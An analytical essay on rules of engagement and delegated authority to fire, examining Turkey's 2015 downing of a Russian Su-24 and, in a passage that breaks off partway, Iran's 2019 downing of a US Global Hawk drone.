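# Standing Authority to Fire: Shootdowns That Became International Crises, and What They Imply for Autonomous Weapons

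## Who may fire, and on whose authority

An unidentified aircraft is flying towards a national border at 900 kilometres an hour and has not answered a radar crew's radio call. It is five kilometres from the border and will cross it in twenty seconds, and the defence minister is not on the line. Who may fire, if anyone, depends on what the minister and the generals decided weeks or years earlier.

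Rules of engagement are orders stating when, against whom and on whose approval a force may use weapons. Some of these orders pre-delegate authority, which means they authorise a pilot, a ship's captain or a missile crew in advance to fire without further approval. This lets them fire sooner, but it also means that a fairly junior officer's shot can start a crisis between states. It remains in dispute whether this happened when Turkey shot down a Russian Su-24 bomber in 2015, or when Iran shot down a US Global Hawk drone in 2019. Air defence systems that fire on pre-set rules raise the same worry about starting a crisis.

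### Standing rules and rules for one operation

Governments tend to keep these orders secret, but a good part of the American text is public. The Department of Defense (2023) answered a freedom-of-information request by releasing 140 pages of its June 2005 standing rules, with many passages blacked out. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), a US Army guide for military lawyers, explains the unclassified parts and treats the 2005 text as still current in 2020.

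The American standing rules remain in force until someone rescinds them. They cover military operations outside US territory, and air and sea defence of the United States itself. Rules for a particular operation are added as "supplemental measures", numbered according to who may approve them. The defence secretary must approve measures 001 to 099. The combatant commanders, the generals and admirals who run the major US commands, may approve the next hundred. Their subordinates may approve most of the rest, unless a superior withholds that authority. This last group includes a heading for air defence measures, but the released copy omits the measures themselves.

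The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* explains that the measures reserved for the highest authorities generally permit something otherwise restricted, while those available at lower levels only restrict. By default, a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic for the mission. So an American captain does not normally need to find a rule that specifically permits a weapon before using it, but he must check that no rule forbids it.

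The released pages include specimen orders for an invented border conflict, which illustrate how closely such rules follow politics. The first order keeps US ships 50 nautical miles off the coasts of both countries. The second lifts this limit because the conflict has died down, and requires the ships to shadow the warships of a third country that may try to restart the conflict, using "all means short of armed force".

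### Self-defence and policing the airspace

Even under that second order, the ships could shoot back. US unit commanders "always retain the inherent right and obligation" to defend their units, and no supplemental measure removes it, though a commander may limit self-defence by individual members of the unit. Force used for any other purpose counts as mission accomplishment, and superiors can impose any political limits they choose on it.

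Policing the airspace normally falls on the mission side of that line. Fighters identify the intruder and escort it out or make it land. The intruder has broken the law by entering, but it has not attacked anyone. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* says that the line between the two purposes is not always clear. An armed aircraft that ignores every call may be lost or about to drop a bomb.

Forces may act in self-defence against a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack under way. The US definition also includes force used directly to obstruct American forces in their duties. Hostile intent is the threat of an imminent attack, which somebody has to infer from signs. The American wording gives that person wide discretion. The judgement "may be made at any level", on the facts known at the time, and imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". When time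 and circumstances permit, US forces should first warn the other side and give it a chance to withdraw.

On 2 August 1964, the destroyer USS *Maddox* fired on three torpedo boats off North Vietnam because her crew inferred that they intended to attack. *Use of Naval Force in Crises*, a Stanford dissertation (Bouchard, 1988), gives the timeline. At 3:00 p.m. the ship's radar showed the boats closing at high speed. *Maddox* turned away from the coast, and at 3:30 she reported the contacts and asked for air support. At 4:05 she fired three shots, as a warning and to find the range, and three minutes later she opened fire in earnest at 9,000 yards. The boats launched four torpedoes, all of which missed. The Americans had fired first, as the principle of anticipatory self-defence entitled them to do.

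US units may also attack a force that has shown no hostile act or intent, once the proper authority has declared it hostile. The orders *Maddox* received after the fight partly resembled such a declaration. She was to treat North Vietnamese forces as "belligerents from first detection" and to destroy any vessel that attacked her.

### How far down the decision goes

Outside self-defence, a government can keep the decision to fire or hand it down. It has four main ways of doing so, which run from the tightest control to the loosest:

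1. Approval for each shot. The crew reports the contact and waits. This is withheld authority: a minister or senior commander keeps the decision and does not pass it down. If the radio link fails, nobody fires.
2. A conditional order. Minutes before the event, a superior gives an order about one identified contact, such as "fire if it crosses the border". The superior knows which aircraft this is and what relations with its owner are like that day. The crew only has to see whether the condition comes true.
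3. Command by negation. The crew reports what it is about to do and goes ahead unless a superior stops it. Silence counts as consent, so here a failed radio link lets the shot go ahead.
4. Standing permission, the full form of pre-delegation. The rules describe a kind of target and a set of circumstances. The crew judges whether the contact fits and fires if it does, and the minister may first hear of the aircraft when it is already down.

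Under a conditional order, a senior person gave permission with a particular aircraft in mind and could weigh the consequences of hitting it. Under a standing permission, the senior person approved only a description of what may be fired on, perhaps years earlier, and nobody above the crew considered the particular aircraft. The two can look the same from outside, because in both cases the pilot fires without asking anybody in the last minute and the government can truthfully announce afterwards that he followed his orders.

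The released American rules give a fairly direct reason for delegating the decision to fire. One appendix, on defending US citizens at sea, gives guidance for emergencies in which there is too little time to reach higher authority or communications are impaired. Real arrangements also mix the four types. The American rules for air operations have one heading for when aircrews may engage an airborne object and another for when area air defence commanders may direct an engagement. The Department of Defense removed the conditions under both headings, so the released text shows that aircrews and commanders each have some authority to fire, but not how much.

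### Weapons control states and identification

Air defence units also use a shorter code, the weapons control state, which a commander can change with a brief radio message. Wikipedia's *Weapons Tight* gives the NATO meanings. Under "weapons hold" a unit may fire only when under attack or on a formal order. Under "weapons tight" it may fire only at targets confirmed as hostile. Under "weapons free" it may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly.

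The crew knows almost nothing about the silent aircraft from the opening. Under weapons hold or weapons tight, it may not fire, because the aircraft has neither attacked nor proved hostile. Under weapons free, it may shoot the aircraft down. The crew has the same evidence in each case, and the weapons control state determines only how it should act when in doubt. It therefore matters who sets the state. Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, the area air defence commander, or a qualified regional or sector deputy, may delegate authority over the state as far down as the tactical level.

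Tight and free both depend on identification, which the US rules call for by any means available, including visual recognition, radio contact, comparison with filed flight plans, electronic interrogation and analysis of the track. Electronic interrogation means sending a coded signal that a transponder aboard the aircraft answers automatically. If there is no answer, the aircraft may belong to an enemy, or its transponder may be broken or switched off. A radar track gives position, height and speed, but the crew has to guess the aircraft's purpose from these. Visual recognition is the surest method, and under the US rules an interceptor should make a visual check when feasible, taking care not to startle the people on board. But this requires a fighter within reach and several minutes, and the crew in the opening example has twenty seconds.

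The same rules give a list of things to consider before firing at an airborne object in self-defence:

- difficulties in identifying it, by eye or electronically
- the presence of civilian aircraft
- the need to let defectors through safely
- the chance that the aircraft is in distress, or that its crew does not know where it is
- whether it is an aircraft with a crew or an unmanned one
- the chance that hijackers have control, or that nobody does.

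This list gives reasons to hesitate. A matching list of signs of hostile intent exists, but the released copy omits it. The copy does include the drafters' caution that "no list of actions will, in all cases, define hostile intent", and that commanders must use their best judgement.

### Tactical and strategic levels

A shot is both a tactical event, a single engagement decided in seconds, and a strategic one that bears on the aims and relations of states. Bouchard divides the strategic level into national leaders and major military commands, and studies how the people at the top lose control of the people on the scene. He calls this decoupling, which occurs when on-scene decisions differ from those that national leaders would have made to suit their own aims in the crisis. Only one of the seven causes he lists is deliberate disobedience. The others include broken communications, a fast-moving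 engagement, ambiguous orders and faulty guidance in the standing instructions, so a crew can follow its orders exactly and still do something its government did not want.

The other side then has to work out which level of command decided to fire. After the *Maddox* fight, US leaders thought a local commander might have attacked without authorisation. President Johnson told aides to play the attack down and ruled out reprisals, though he warned Hanoi of "grave consequences" if it happened again. But by Bouchard's account, North Vietnamese naval headquarters had ordered preparations for battle early on the morning of the fight.

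### The law on intruding aircraft

Under Article 1 of the Chicago Convention of 1944, the basic treaty on civil aviation, every state has complete and exclusive sovereignty over the air above its land and territorial sea. Article 3 bars state aircraft, including military ones, from flying over another country without its permission. Aircraft have no equivalent of the right of innocent passage that ships have through territorial waters. Just Security's *Legally Available Options in Response to Russia’s Penetrations of NATO Airspace* (2025) points out that even a mistaken crossing is a violation. An uncontrollable cause such as bad weather may excuse it, but negligence does not.

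The law is much less settled on what a state may do about a military aircraft that intrudes into its airspace. No treaty rule covers it. In *An Assessment of the Russian Jet Downed by Turkey*, Doğru and Güçlüten (2022) find that governments' responses have ranged from silence or a diplomatic protest to forced landings and missiles. The two scholars, both at Turkish universities, think a state must first tell a deliberate intruder that it is trespassing, then order it to leave or land. In their view, the state may shoot the aircraft down if it does not comply or may be dangerous, and no warning is necessary when hostile intent is plain and the threat is serious.

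Just Security, a forum on national security law, published a stricter reading of the law for aircraft with people aboard. The crew have a right to life under human rights law, so a state enforcing its border may use lethal force only when strictly necessary to protect life. Any other lethal force must be in self-defence against an armed attack that has begun or is imminent. Most of the experts who drafted the Tallinn Manual, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, took this view when they discussed intruding state aircraft. Some thought the violation of territory was enough to justify force.

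In practice the two positions are closer than they sound, because so much depends on what counts as an armed attack. The United States includes any unlawful use of force, while the International Court of Justice includes only the gravest uses. The Just Security analysis follows the court, yet it still concludes that armed jets that enter at a time of high tension and do not leave when told to may reasonably count as an unfolding attack. On that argument, an ignored warning is a large part of the legal case for firing, even though the formal ground is self-defence.

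Drones are a simpler case because they have no crew with a right to life and a state may destroy them under its own domestic law. The responses to Russian incursions in September 2025 fit this distinction. When more than two dozen Russian drones entered Poland, Polish and Dutch fighters shot down four. When three Russian MiG-31s spent about twelve minutes in Estonian airspace later that month, allied fighters escorted them out without firing, and NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said there had been "no immediate threat assessed". A state that is neutral in a war has a further ground for firing, because it has a duty to keep the warring parties' aircraft out, by force if necessary. Switzerland shot down both Allied and Axis planes on that basis in the Second World War.

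Civil aircraft have far stronger protection. On 1 September 1983 the Soviet Union shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, and the following year states added Article 3 bis to the Chicago Convention. Under it they must refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft, though they may order one that has strayed to land at an airport they choose. Doğru and Güçlüten read the ban as not quite absolute, so that a state may use force against an aircraft that disobeys, in proportion to the danger it creates. A hijacked airliner is a hard case, for which the American standing rules refer the commander to a separate instruction on hijacked and derelict aircraft.

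## The Turkish Su-24 case: what kind of permission led to the shot

On 24 November 2015, a Turkish F-16 fighter shot down a Russian Su-24 bomber at the Syrian border. According to Defense News' *Turkey shoots down Russian jet on Syrian border* (2015), no NATO member had destroyed a Russian or Soviet military aircraft since the 1950s. Turkish officials and officers have since given four versions of who decided to fire. They cannot all be true, and each implies a different way of delegating the authority to fire. All four versions rest on rules that date from 2012, when Turkey lost an aircraft of its own.

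### From Syrian aircraft to any aircraft

On 22 June 2012 Syria shot down an RF-4E, an unarmed Turkish reconnaissance jet, killing both crew. According to Daily Sabah, the Turkish General Staff said that the jet was on a radar-test flight in international airspace and that Syria fired without warning. Syria said one of its anti-aircraft batteries had hit the jet over Syrian waters. Investigators found no trace of explosives or munitions on the debris, so ORSAM, an Ankara research centre, judged that the evidence did not settle how the aircraft came down. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, then prime minister, protested that a short border violation "can never be a pretext for an attack". The Turkey specialist Henri Barkey recalled the remark in *An Unnecessary Crisis*, after Turkey had shot down the Russian Su-24.

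Turkey then tightened its rules. Erdoğan announced that any military element that approached from Syria and posed a danger "will be treated as a military target", as quoted in The Moscow Times' *Did Erdogan ‘Personally Authorize’ Shooting Down of Russian Jet?*. The armed forces already had a secret directive on rules of engagement, MY 228-3(A). Under it, according to Doğru and Güçlüten, the unit on the spot tells an intruder to leave and informs senior commands, then sends fighters, and may fire if the intruder still does not leave. In March 2013, a circular from the prime minister's office changed this procedure for military aircraft coming from Syria. Doğru and Güçlüten conclude from Erdoğan's statements that authority to apply the rules also moved to lower levels of command.

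They take the change to mean that Turkey would fire without warning. But Aaron Stein of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told reporters that Turkey would presume an approaching jet was a threat and warn it away, and reserved the right to act if the pilot ignored the warning. Turkey's actions fit Stein's description better. Doğru and Güçlüten report that Turkey shot down a Syrian Mi-17 helicopter on 16 September 2013 and a Syrian MiG-23 fighter on 23 March 2014, each time after the crew had ignored warnings. Justin Bronk, in RUSI's *Of Falcons and Fencers*, counts another MiG-23 in 2013, which Doğru and Güçlüten do not list. In May 2015 Turkish jets also fired at a Syrian helicopter.

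Russia began bombing in Syria on 30 September 2015, and its aircraft crossed into Turkey on 3 and 4 October. Turkish F-16s intercepted them and made them turn back. Bronk reports that during one of these encounters a Russian Su-30 fighter kept its fire-control radar locked on the F-16s for more than five minutes. Russia blamed bad weather and inexperience. Turkey's public rule covered every military aircraft coming from Syria, and a radar lock is much more threatening than a stray helicopter, yet nobody fired. In practice, Turkey was treating Russian aircraft differently.

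Prime Minister Ahmet Davutoğlu closed that gap, at least on paper. According to International Crisis Group's *An Alarming New Escalation in the Syria War* (2015), he announced on 5 October that the rules applied to aircraft from Syria, Russia or anywhere else, and that the military had "clear instructions". The written instruction seems to have come later. In Hürriyet Daily News' *I ordered military to down any jet coming from Syria*, Davutoğlu says he issued it on 10 October, and explains that the prime minister customarily gives the General Staff its rules of engagement in a written directive. The 2012 instruction had named Syrian planes. Because of the Russian violations, he extended it to anything that breached Turkish airspace. On 16 October Turkey shot down a small drone of unknown nationality, which Bronk suspected was Russian.

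The passage Davutoğlu quoted from his directive covers when the air force may fire and against whom, but not whether a pilot who met a Russian aircraft had to ask permission first. Most of the later dispute is about that question.

### The morning of 24 November

Both governments published timings. Russia's appear to be in Moscow time, an hour ahead of Turkish time, so the list below converts them.

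- 7:40. An F-16 took off from Diyarbakir air base, by Russia's account.
- About 8:10. Turkish F-16s were in the border area, also by Russia's account. Seton Hall University reports a briefing by Viktor Bondarev, commander of the Russian air force, who said that they had been there for an hour and a quarter before the shot and were "poised to attack".
- About 9:19. Turkish radar controllers began calling two aircraft that were flying towards the Yayladağı district of Hatay province. The Turkish Embassy in Washington's *Press Release on Violation of the Turkish Airspace* counts ten warnings in five minutes on Guard, the international emergency channel, each telling the aircraft to turn south.
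- 9:24:05. By Turkey's account both aircraft crossed the border at 19,000 feet, one five miles behind the other. They went 1.15 miles deep and covered 1.36 miles inside Turkey in 17 seconds.
- 9:24:22 at the latest. The leading aircraft had left. An F-16 hit the other one while it was still in Turkish airspace, Turkey says, and it crashed in Syria. The Turkish Embassy in Tokyo's *Downing of the Aircraft Which Has Violated the Turkish Airspace* (2015) adds that falling debris injured two Turks.

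Russia's defence ministry maintained that the aircraft never left Syria and that nobody warned its crew. Vladimir Putin said it was one kilometre inside Syria when the missile struck, and three days later Bondarev said it was two. Sessa-Hawkins (2015) reported in *Surviving Russian pilot claims he was not in Turkish airspace* that Konstantin Murakhtin, the surviving crew member, also denied both the incursion and the warnings. He may have been honest about the warnings, since some analysts pointed out that the Su-24's standard radio could not receive the Guard channel without optional equipment.

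Turkey's allies mostly backed its account. NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said that information from other allies matched Turkey's version, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Turkey downs Russian attack jet near Syria's border* (2015). A spokesman for the American-led coalition in Syria confirmed the ten warnings. US officials also thought the aircraft had entered Turkey for a matter of seconds, though one of them, speaking anonymously, judged from its heat signature that the missile hit after the aircraft had returned to Syria. So the incursion probably happened, but it is less certain where the missile struck.

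The Turkish embassy in Washington says that one aircraft left "upon continued warnings" while the other carried on, but the first may simply have flown straight across. The aircraft were five miles apart, and the strip of Turkey they crossed was less than a mile and a half wide. If they followed the same line, the leader had left before the other entered.

### The speed problem

The embassy's figures also imply a speed. It did not specify the kind of mile, but its depth of 1.15 miles is one nautical mile converted into ordinary (statute) miles, so the track length is presumably in statute miles too. Then 1.36 miles is 2.19 kilometres, and

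2.19 km ÷ 17 s ≈ 0.129 km/s ≈ 464 km/h.

Taken as nautical miles, the same figure gives about 533 km/h. Either is slow for a bomber that can reach 1,300.

Two astrophysicists at the Belgian university KU Leuven thought the speed implied by Turkey's account was impossibly slow. Motherboard's *Can Physics Prove If We're Being Lied to* sets out their argument and the replies to it. They rounded the aircraft's track across Turkey to 2 kilometres, which at the claimed 17 seconds gave 420 km/h, and compared this with video of the crash. The aircraft took about 30 seconds to reach the ground. An object in free fall drops roughly 4,500 metres in that time, which is not far from the altitude both governments gave. The Turkish map put the wreck 8 kilometres from the point where the missile struck. To cover that distance in 30 seconds, the aircraft would have needed a speed of about 980 km/h, and at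 that speed it would have crossed Turkey in 7 seconds. The physicists also disputed the Russian map, which showed the stricken aircraft making a right-angled turn. They estimated that this turn would have needed about 70 times the force of gravity.

Critics replied that a falling aircraft still produces lift and is slowed by drag, and that the video starts after the missile struck. If the camera missed only ten seconds, the estimated speed drops to 720 km/h. At 464 km/h, the wreck would have needed about 62 seconds to travel 8 kilometres, ignoring drag, so the Turkish figures are consistent if the aircraft glided for half a minute before anyone began filming. A reader who described himself as a retired Turkish major general wrote that the video shows the wings spread, as in a ground attack, when a Su-24 flies at perhaps 450 to 550 km/h. That range includes 464 km/h. The speed is therefore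 a reason to be wary of the 17-second figure, but it does not refute it.

The minutes before the aircraft reached the border matter more for the question of who decided to fire. When the warnings began, five minutes before the border, the aircraft was about 39 kilometres away if it was flying at 464 km/h, or about 80 at the physicists' estimate of its speed. According to Motherboard, the physicists objected that warnings from so far off were speculation, since a jet can turn at the last moment. The objection is fair, but starting the warnings that early also left someone in Turkey five minutes to phone for a decision.

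The shot itself left no time for debate during the incursion. Later analysis suggested that the F-16 fired a radar-guided missile from 14 to 19 kilometres away. At an average of a kilometre a second, the missile would have taken 14 to 19 seconds to arrive. To hit the Su-24 inside Turkey, the pilot would have had to fire within about three seconds of the crossing, or slightly before it. Someone must have already decided to fire if the plane crossed the border.

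### What the shot cost

Both Russian airmen ejected. Syrian rebels shot and killed the pilot, Oleg Peshkov, as he parachuted down. Rebels also killed Alexander Pozynich, a Russian marine who had come with the rescue helicopters. A rescue party brought back the other airman, Murakhtin.

Putin called the shootdown a "stab in the back". Within two days Russia had cut military contacts with Turkey and stationed the cruiser *Moskva*, armed with long-range air defence missiles, off the Syrian coast. It also sent S-400 missiles, its most advanced air defence system, to its Syrian air base and announced that fighters would escort its bombers. Turkey moved a radar-jamming system to the border. Barkey thought the S-400s were the most worrying result because they would make flying over Syria harder for all of Turkey's allies.

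A Russian decree of 28 November stopped charter flights and package holidays to Turkey and banned some Turkish goods. From 1 January 2016, Russia also ended visa-free travel and forbade employers to extend the contracts of Turkish workers. The two presidents had hoped to raise trade to 100 billion dollars by 2023, and Turkey bought about two thirds of its natural gas from Russia. Relations stayed poor for seven months, according to *Evaluating the Fighter Jet Crisis in Turkish-Russian Relations* (2017), until Erdoğan sent Putin a letter of regret in June 2016. The two men met in St Petersburg that August.

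On 15 July 2016, between the letter and the meeting, part of the Turkish military attempted a coup. The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in the United States. The next day the mayor of Ankara, Melih Gökçek, said on television that the airmen who had shot down the Su-24 were among the plotters, and by 19 July the authorities had arrested two pilots, according to The Moscow Times' *Ankara Arrests Pilots Behind Shootdown of Russian Bomber* (2016). Six years later, Doğru and Güçlüten wrote that it was still unconfirmed whether the pilots had fired to provoke a war. They defend the shot as lawful but think Turkey acted hastily and did not foresee the political and economic damage.

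### Four accounts of the decision

| Account | Who decided | Did they know it was Russian? | Form of authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish government, November 2015 | The pilot, under a standing order | No | Standing permission, whatever the nationality |
| Deputy Prime Minister Şimşek, July 2016 | The pilot, personally | Not stated | Standing permission, used at the pilot's discretion |
| *Hürriyet*'s unnamed source, November 2015 | The pilots, while two generals knew and did not stop them | Not stated | Command by negation |
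| Colonel Durmuş, August 2017 | General Ünal, by telephone | Yes | Withheld authority, used to give a conditional order |

On the day of the shootdown, Daily Sabah (2015) reported a senior official's statement that Turkey had defended its territory under its rules of engagement and had not acted against any particular country. Two days later, the foreign ministry said it had learned the plane's nationality only from Russian announcements after the event. It also said it had told the Russian ambassador in October that pilots had "standing orders" to shoot down any military aircraft violating the border from Syria, regardless of nationality. According to some early reports, Davutoğlu himself gave the command that morning. He later took responsibility for the order, but said it was a general instruction about Turkish airspace, not about a specific plane.

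Turkey may not have known that the plane was Russian, since Syria flew Su-24s too. According to Barkey, Erdoğan first saw nothing to apologise for, but within days of the shootdown he said that Turkey would probably have acted differently had it known. If the pilots had orders to fire whatever the plane's nationality, knowing it should have changed nothing. Either the orders treated Russian aircraft differently, or Erdoğan regretted that they did not.

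On 23 July 2016, a week after the coup attempt, deputy prime minister Mehmet Şimşek told TASS, the Russian state news agency, that the downing "was not political" and that the pilots had later joined the coup plotters. Three days later, TASS quoted him as saying that the pilot had made the decision personally, under rules that delegate to the military the right to react. In Newsweek's *Erdogan ally says Turkish pilot decided to down Russian jet*, Yasin Aktay, a deputy chairman of the governing party, argued that a pilot may spare an aircraft that has crossed the border briefly and is leaving, and that firing on one that was clearly leaving "raises questions".

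This version still describes pre-delegation, as the government's first version did, but it shifts the blame to the pilot. If he had permission to fire rather than a standing order that required it, firing was his choice, and he might have had motives of his own. The geopolitical analyst George Friedman thought Erdoğan was using the coup to show Moscow that Erdoğan's enemies were responsible. Davutoğlu, who had left office by then, did not accept the new version. He said that there had been no problem in how the military applied the rules, and that he would take the same political responsibility again.

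The Turkish newspaper *Hürriyet* had meanwhile quoted an unnamed source as saying that pilots have full authority to respond to a threat without further approval, while their commanders follow every step in real time. As the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN relayed the story, the pilots briefed Lieutenant General Mehmet Şanver and the air force commander, Abidin Ünal, within the five minutes, received no order to cancel, and went ahead. In this account, the pilots fired under command by negation, meaning they needed no further approval but either general could have stopped them.

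Staff Colonel Ali Durmuş described a different procedure in court testimony on 15 August 2017, according to The Citizen's *Turkey Intentionally Shot Down a Russian Warplane in 2015, Court Documents Reveal*. Pilots and ground controllers had authority to fire on Syrian aircraft, because Syria had shot down a Turkish plane and Turkey wanted to be able to react quickly. For Russian aircraft, that authority stayed with the air force commander because, Durmuş said, an experienced commander could better judge what the country's strategic and foreign policy interests required. So when the air force's combat command telephoned Ünal about two Russian planes circling near the border, he told them to shoot if the planes crossed, and hung up. One crossed a few minutes later, and the pilots fired on the controllers' orders.

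In this account, Turkey had one rule for Syrian aircraft and another for Russian aircraft. The rule for Russian aircraft required a general to take Russia into account before anyone fired, and he had a few minutes to do so.

### How far to trust them

Durmuş's testimony is the most detailed of the four accounts, but it comes from the most doubtful source. He was a defendant in the coup trials, and the court sentenced him to 79 life terms and 3,901 years in prison. Ünal appeared on the other side. According to Daily Sabah's *Former air force chief recounts FETÖ coup, his abduction at court* (2018), he told the court that he had tried to have the plotters' aircraft called back and that he had been abducted. Durmuş therefore had good reason to blame Ünal, and he said that whoever gave the order was responsible and that the pilot and controller were not. The Citizen's report also does not establish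 that Durmuş heard the telephone call himself.

The testimony reached the public through Nordic Monitor, a website run from Sweden by Abdullah Bozkurt, an exiled Turkish journalist and fierce opponent of the government. Bozkurt tends to claim more than his documents show. In 2019 his site reported that Erdoğan had authorised the downing, based on a military lawyer's paper that The Moscow Times could not authenticate. The relevant passage only quoted the general rule that Erdoğan had announced before he became president. In Middle East Forum's *Turkish Intel Agency MIT Responsible for 2015 Murder of Downed Russian Pilot*, which gets the dead pilot's name wrong, Bozkurt writes that Ünal gave the order to fire with the government's approval. The passages that The Citizen quotes from Durmuş do not show the government approving this particular shot.

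Still, other evidence supports several parts of the testimony. Doğru and Güçlüten found, without relying on Durmuş, that Turkey had passed authority down for aircraft coming from Syria. Turkey's restraint on 3 and 4 October is consistent with a separate rule for Russian aircraft, but it cannot show that the rule was still in force after Davutoğlu's directive a week later. The rule could have remained in force, because adding Russian aircraft to the list of permitted targets does not by itself determine who must approve the shot.

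The best-supported point is that Ünal knew beforehand. *Hürriyet*'s source had said so by 27 November 2015, when Russian Aviation's *Turkish Pilots Informed Air Force Commander Before Downing Russian Su-24* (2015) repeated the story. There was no coup trial then, and no Turkish official was yet trying to blame a rogue pilot for the shot. The source is not strong, because nobody knows who it was and the reports that relay it disagree about what post Şanver held. Durmuş could also have read the story in the newspaper. But it is hard to see why someone who wanted to protect the air force in November 2015 would have made up a claim that its commander knew.

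Şimşek's version has the least support. He offered it when Turkey was eager to repair relations with Russia, and it contradicts Davutoğlu, who had issued the rules as prime minister. It also fits poorly with the timing of the missile, since a pilot who had to launch almost at the instant of the crossing would not have had time to see whether the intruder was leaving.

Some outside observers doubted from the start that a standing rule fully explained the shootdown. Barkey considered whether the rules obliged the F-16s to fire or Turkey had decided in advance to hit the next intruder, and found neither explanation completely satisfying. He thought that attacking a Russian aircraft was far too important a decision to leave to a pilot or a ground controller, and that five minutes gave the military ample time to consult the politicians. He leaned towards the view that the act was deliberate and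 that Erdoğan was behind it. *Clash of the titans brings down a Russian jet*, a Brookings analysis, likewise attributes the decision to politics as well as to the rules. After the terrorist attacks in Paris on 13 November, Putin was at the centre of the diplomacy over Syria and Erdoğan seemed sidelined. On this reading, Erdoğan was defending Turkey's interests in the region, as well as the Turkmen, an ethnically Turkish people in northern Syria whose fighters Turkey supported and Russia was bombing. These arguments show that Turkish leaders had reasons to want the shootdown and time to order it, but not that any of them did order it.

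### How much was pre-delegated

The politicians did delegate the decision to fire. In all four versions, the government had decided beforehand what the air force could shoot at, and there is no good evidence that Davutoğlu or Erdoğan considered this particular flight before the missile hit it. Ministers had approved a description of permitted targets, "all that breaches the Turkish air space", some six weeks earlier.

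It is much less clear that the authority to fire was delegated to the pilot. If Durmuş told the truth, the delegation stopped at Ünal, who knew whose aircraft it was and gave a conditional order about it. If *Hürriyet*'s source was right, the pilots had the authority, but Ünal had a chance to stop them and didn't. In both accounts, the head of the air force was involved before the shot, and the crisis began with his judgement or his failure to exercise it. The evidence for this is thin, but it is better than the evidence that a pilot acted alone.

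The government's version remains possible, and it is the only one of the four in which the crew acted only on a standing order against an aircraft nobody had identified. For it to be true, controllers must have spent five minutes calling two bombers near a border where Russian aircraft had already caused two diplomatic protests, while no one with the authority to stop the shot asked whose bombers they were.

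## The Iranian Global Hawk case: inferring intent from a shot

Early on 20 June 2019, Iran's Revolutionary Guards, who answer only to Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, shot down a US Navy RQ-4A Global Hawk, a surveillance drone with a wider wingspan than a Boeing 737. President Donald Trump had to decide whether to bomb Iran in return, and it mattered to him whether Iran's leaders had ordered the shot or a local commander had fired on his own authority or by mistake. The United States had about a day to work this out, whereas Turkish officials had months to revise their account of who decided to fire on the Su-24.

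Relations between the United States and Iran were already bad. Trump had pulled out of the nuclear deal the year before and brought back sanctions. On 13 June someone attacked two tankers in the Gulf of Oman, and the United States blamed Iran, which denied responsibility.

### Where the drone was

The two governments agree on when the drone was shot down but not where. U.S. Central Command (2019), which runs American operations in the Middle East, put the shot at about 11:35 p.m. GMT on 19 June, or 4:05 a.m. on the 20th in Iran. According to U.S. Air Forces Central Command (2019), the drone was over the Strait of Hormuz, about 34 kilometres from the nearest point on the Iranian coast, and had never entered Iranian airspace. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, tweeted coordinates inside Iranian airspace, near Kouh-e Mobarak on the southern coast. He then released a map showing a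 position 1.5 kilometres from the first, as Roque points out in *US confirms Poseidon was close to Global Hawk downed by Iran*.

That discrepancy is small compared with the gap between the two governments. A state's territorial sea can extend 12 nautical miles, about 22 kilometres, so by the American figure the drone was about 12 kilometres outside Iran's. The margin may have been smaller, because the territorial sea is measured from a baseline that need not follow the shore. The map legend in IRNA's *Zarif Clarifies Details of U.S. Spy Drone* (2019) includes such a baseline, with internal waters on its landward side. A commentator in U.S. Naval Institute's *The Global Hawk Shoot Down* asked whether other states accept Iran's baselines.

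The available evidence favours the American position, though most of it comes from the Americans. The War Zone's *Here’s Everything We Know About The U.S. Strikes On Iran* (2019) judged that the images the US government released supported its claim. Iran displayed wreckage that it said it had recovered from its own waters, but released nothing to show where it was found. Nikolai Patrushev, secretary of Russia's Security Council, said that, according to Russian military intelligence, the drone was in Iranian airspace.

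### The last warning and the aircraft Iran spared

Brigadier General Amirali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, said that Iran had tried to warn the drone off. In CGTN's *General* (2019), he says that the army gave a second warning at 3:55 a.m., that the drone kept approaching on the same course, and that at 4:05 "we were obliged to shoot it down". He argued that a drone can relay a warning to its operators thousands of kilometres away. Other reports of his remarks differ. In Middle East Eye's *Iranian press review*, he counts four warnings, the last ten minutes before the shot. According to NIAC (2019), an Iranian American organisation, he put the last warning at 3:00 and the shot at 4:00. The 4:05 launch matches the American time, so the version with a ten-minute gap is probably more accurate.

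Hajizadeh also said that an American P-8, a crewed patrol aircraft, had entered Iranian airspace near the drone with 35 people aboard, and that Iran could have shot it down but chose not to. The US military confirmed that a P-8 was close by. Roque notes that the type normally has a crew of eight and carries at most 20 people, so the figure of 35 is doubtful. According to The War Zone, the American images indicate that the P-8 was slightly closer to the Iranian coast than the drone, though still in international airspace.

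If the Guards had been firing at anything they considered an intruder, the P-8 should have been a target too. Perhaps someone chose between the two aircraft, or the battery's rules allowed it to fire only at drones. The battery's crew may also not have had a good shot at the P-8, in which case Hajizadeh later presented this as restraint. The Americans confirmed that the P-8 was there, but only Iran could know why nobody fired at it.

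### Who gave the order

The Guards' commanders immediately claimed responsibility for the shootdown. General Hossein Salami, their commander-in-chief, said it carried a "clear, decisive, firm and accurate message", according to statements collected by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). Hajizadeh said the purpose was to warn American forces. An expert whom Business Insider consulted thought Iran had carefully chosen a way to hit back without provoking a full-scale war.

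Trump, by contrast, told reporters shortly after noon on 20 June, "I find it hard to believe it was intentional." He suggested that somebody "loose and stupid" had done it, perhaps "a general or somebody" making a mistake. *'How Many People Will Be Killed?'* (Lemire, Mascaro and Riechmann, 2019) reports that he had just come from a briefing and seemed to be passing on what he had learned there. But shortly before Trump spoke, Lieutenant General Joseph Guastella, his air commander in the region, had told the press that the attack was an attempt to disrupt American surveillance (Fortune, 2019).

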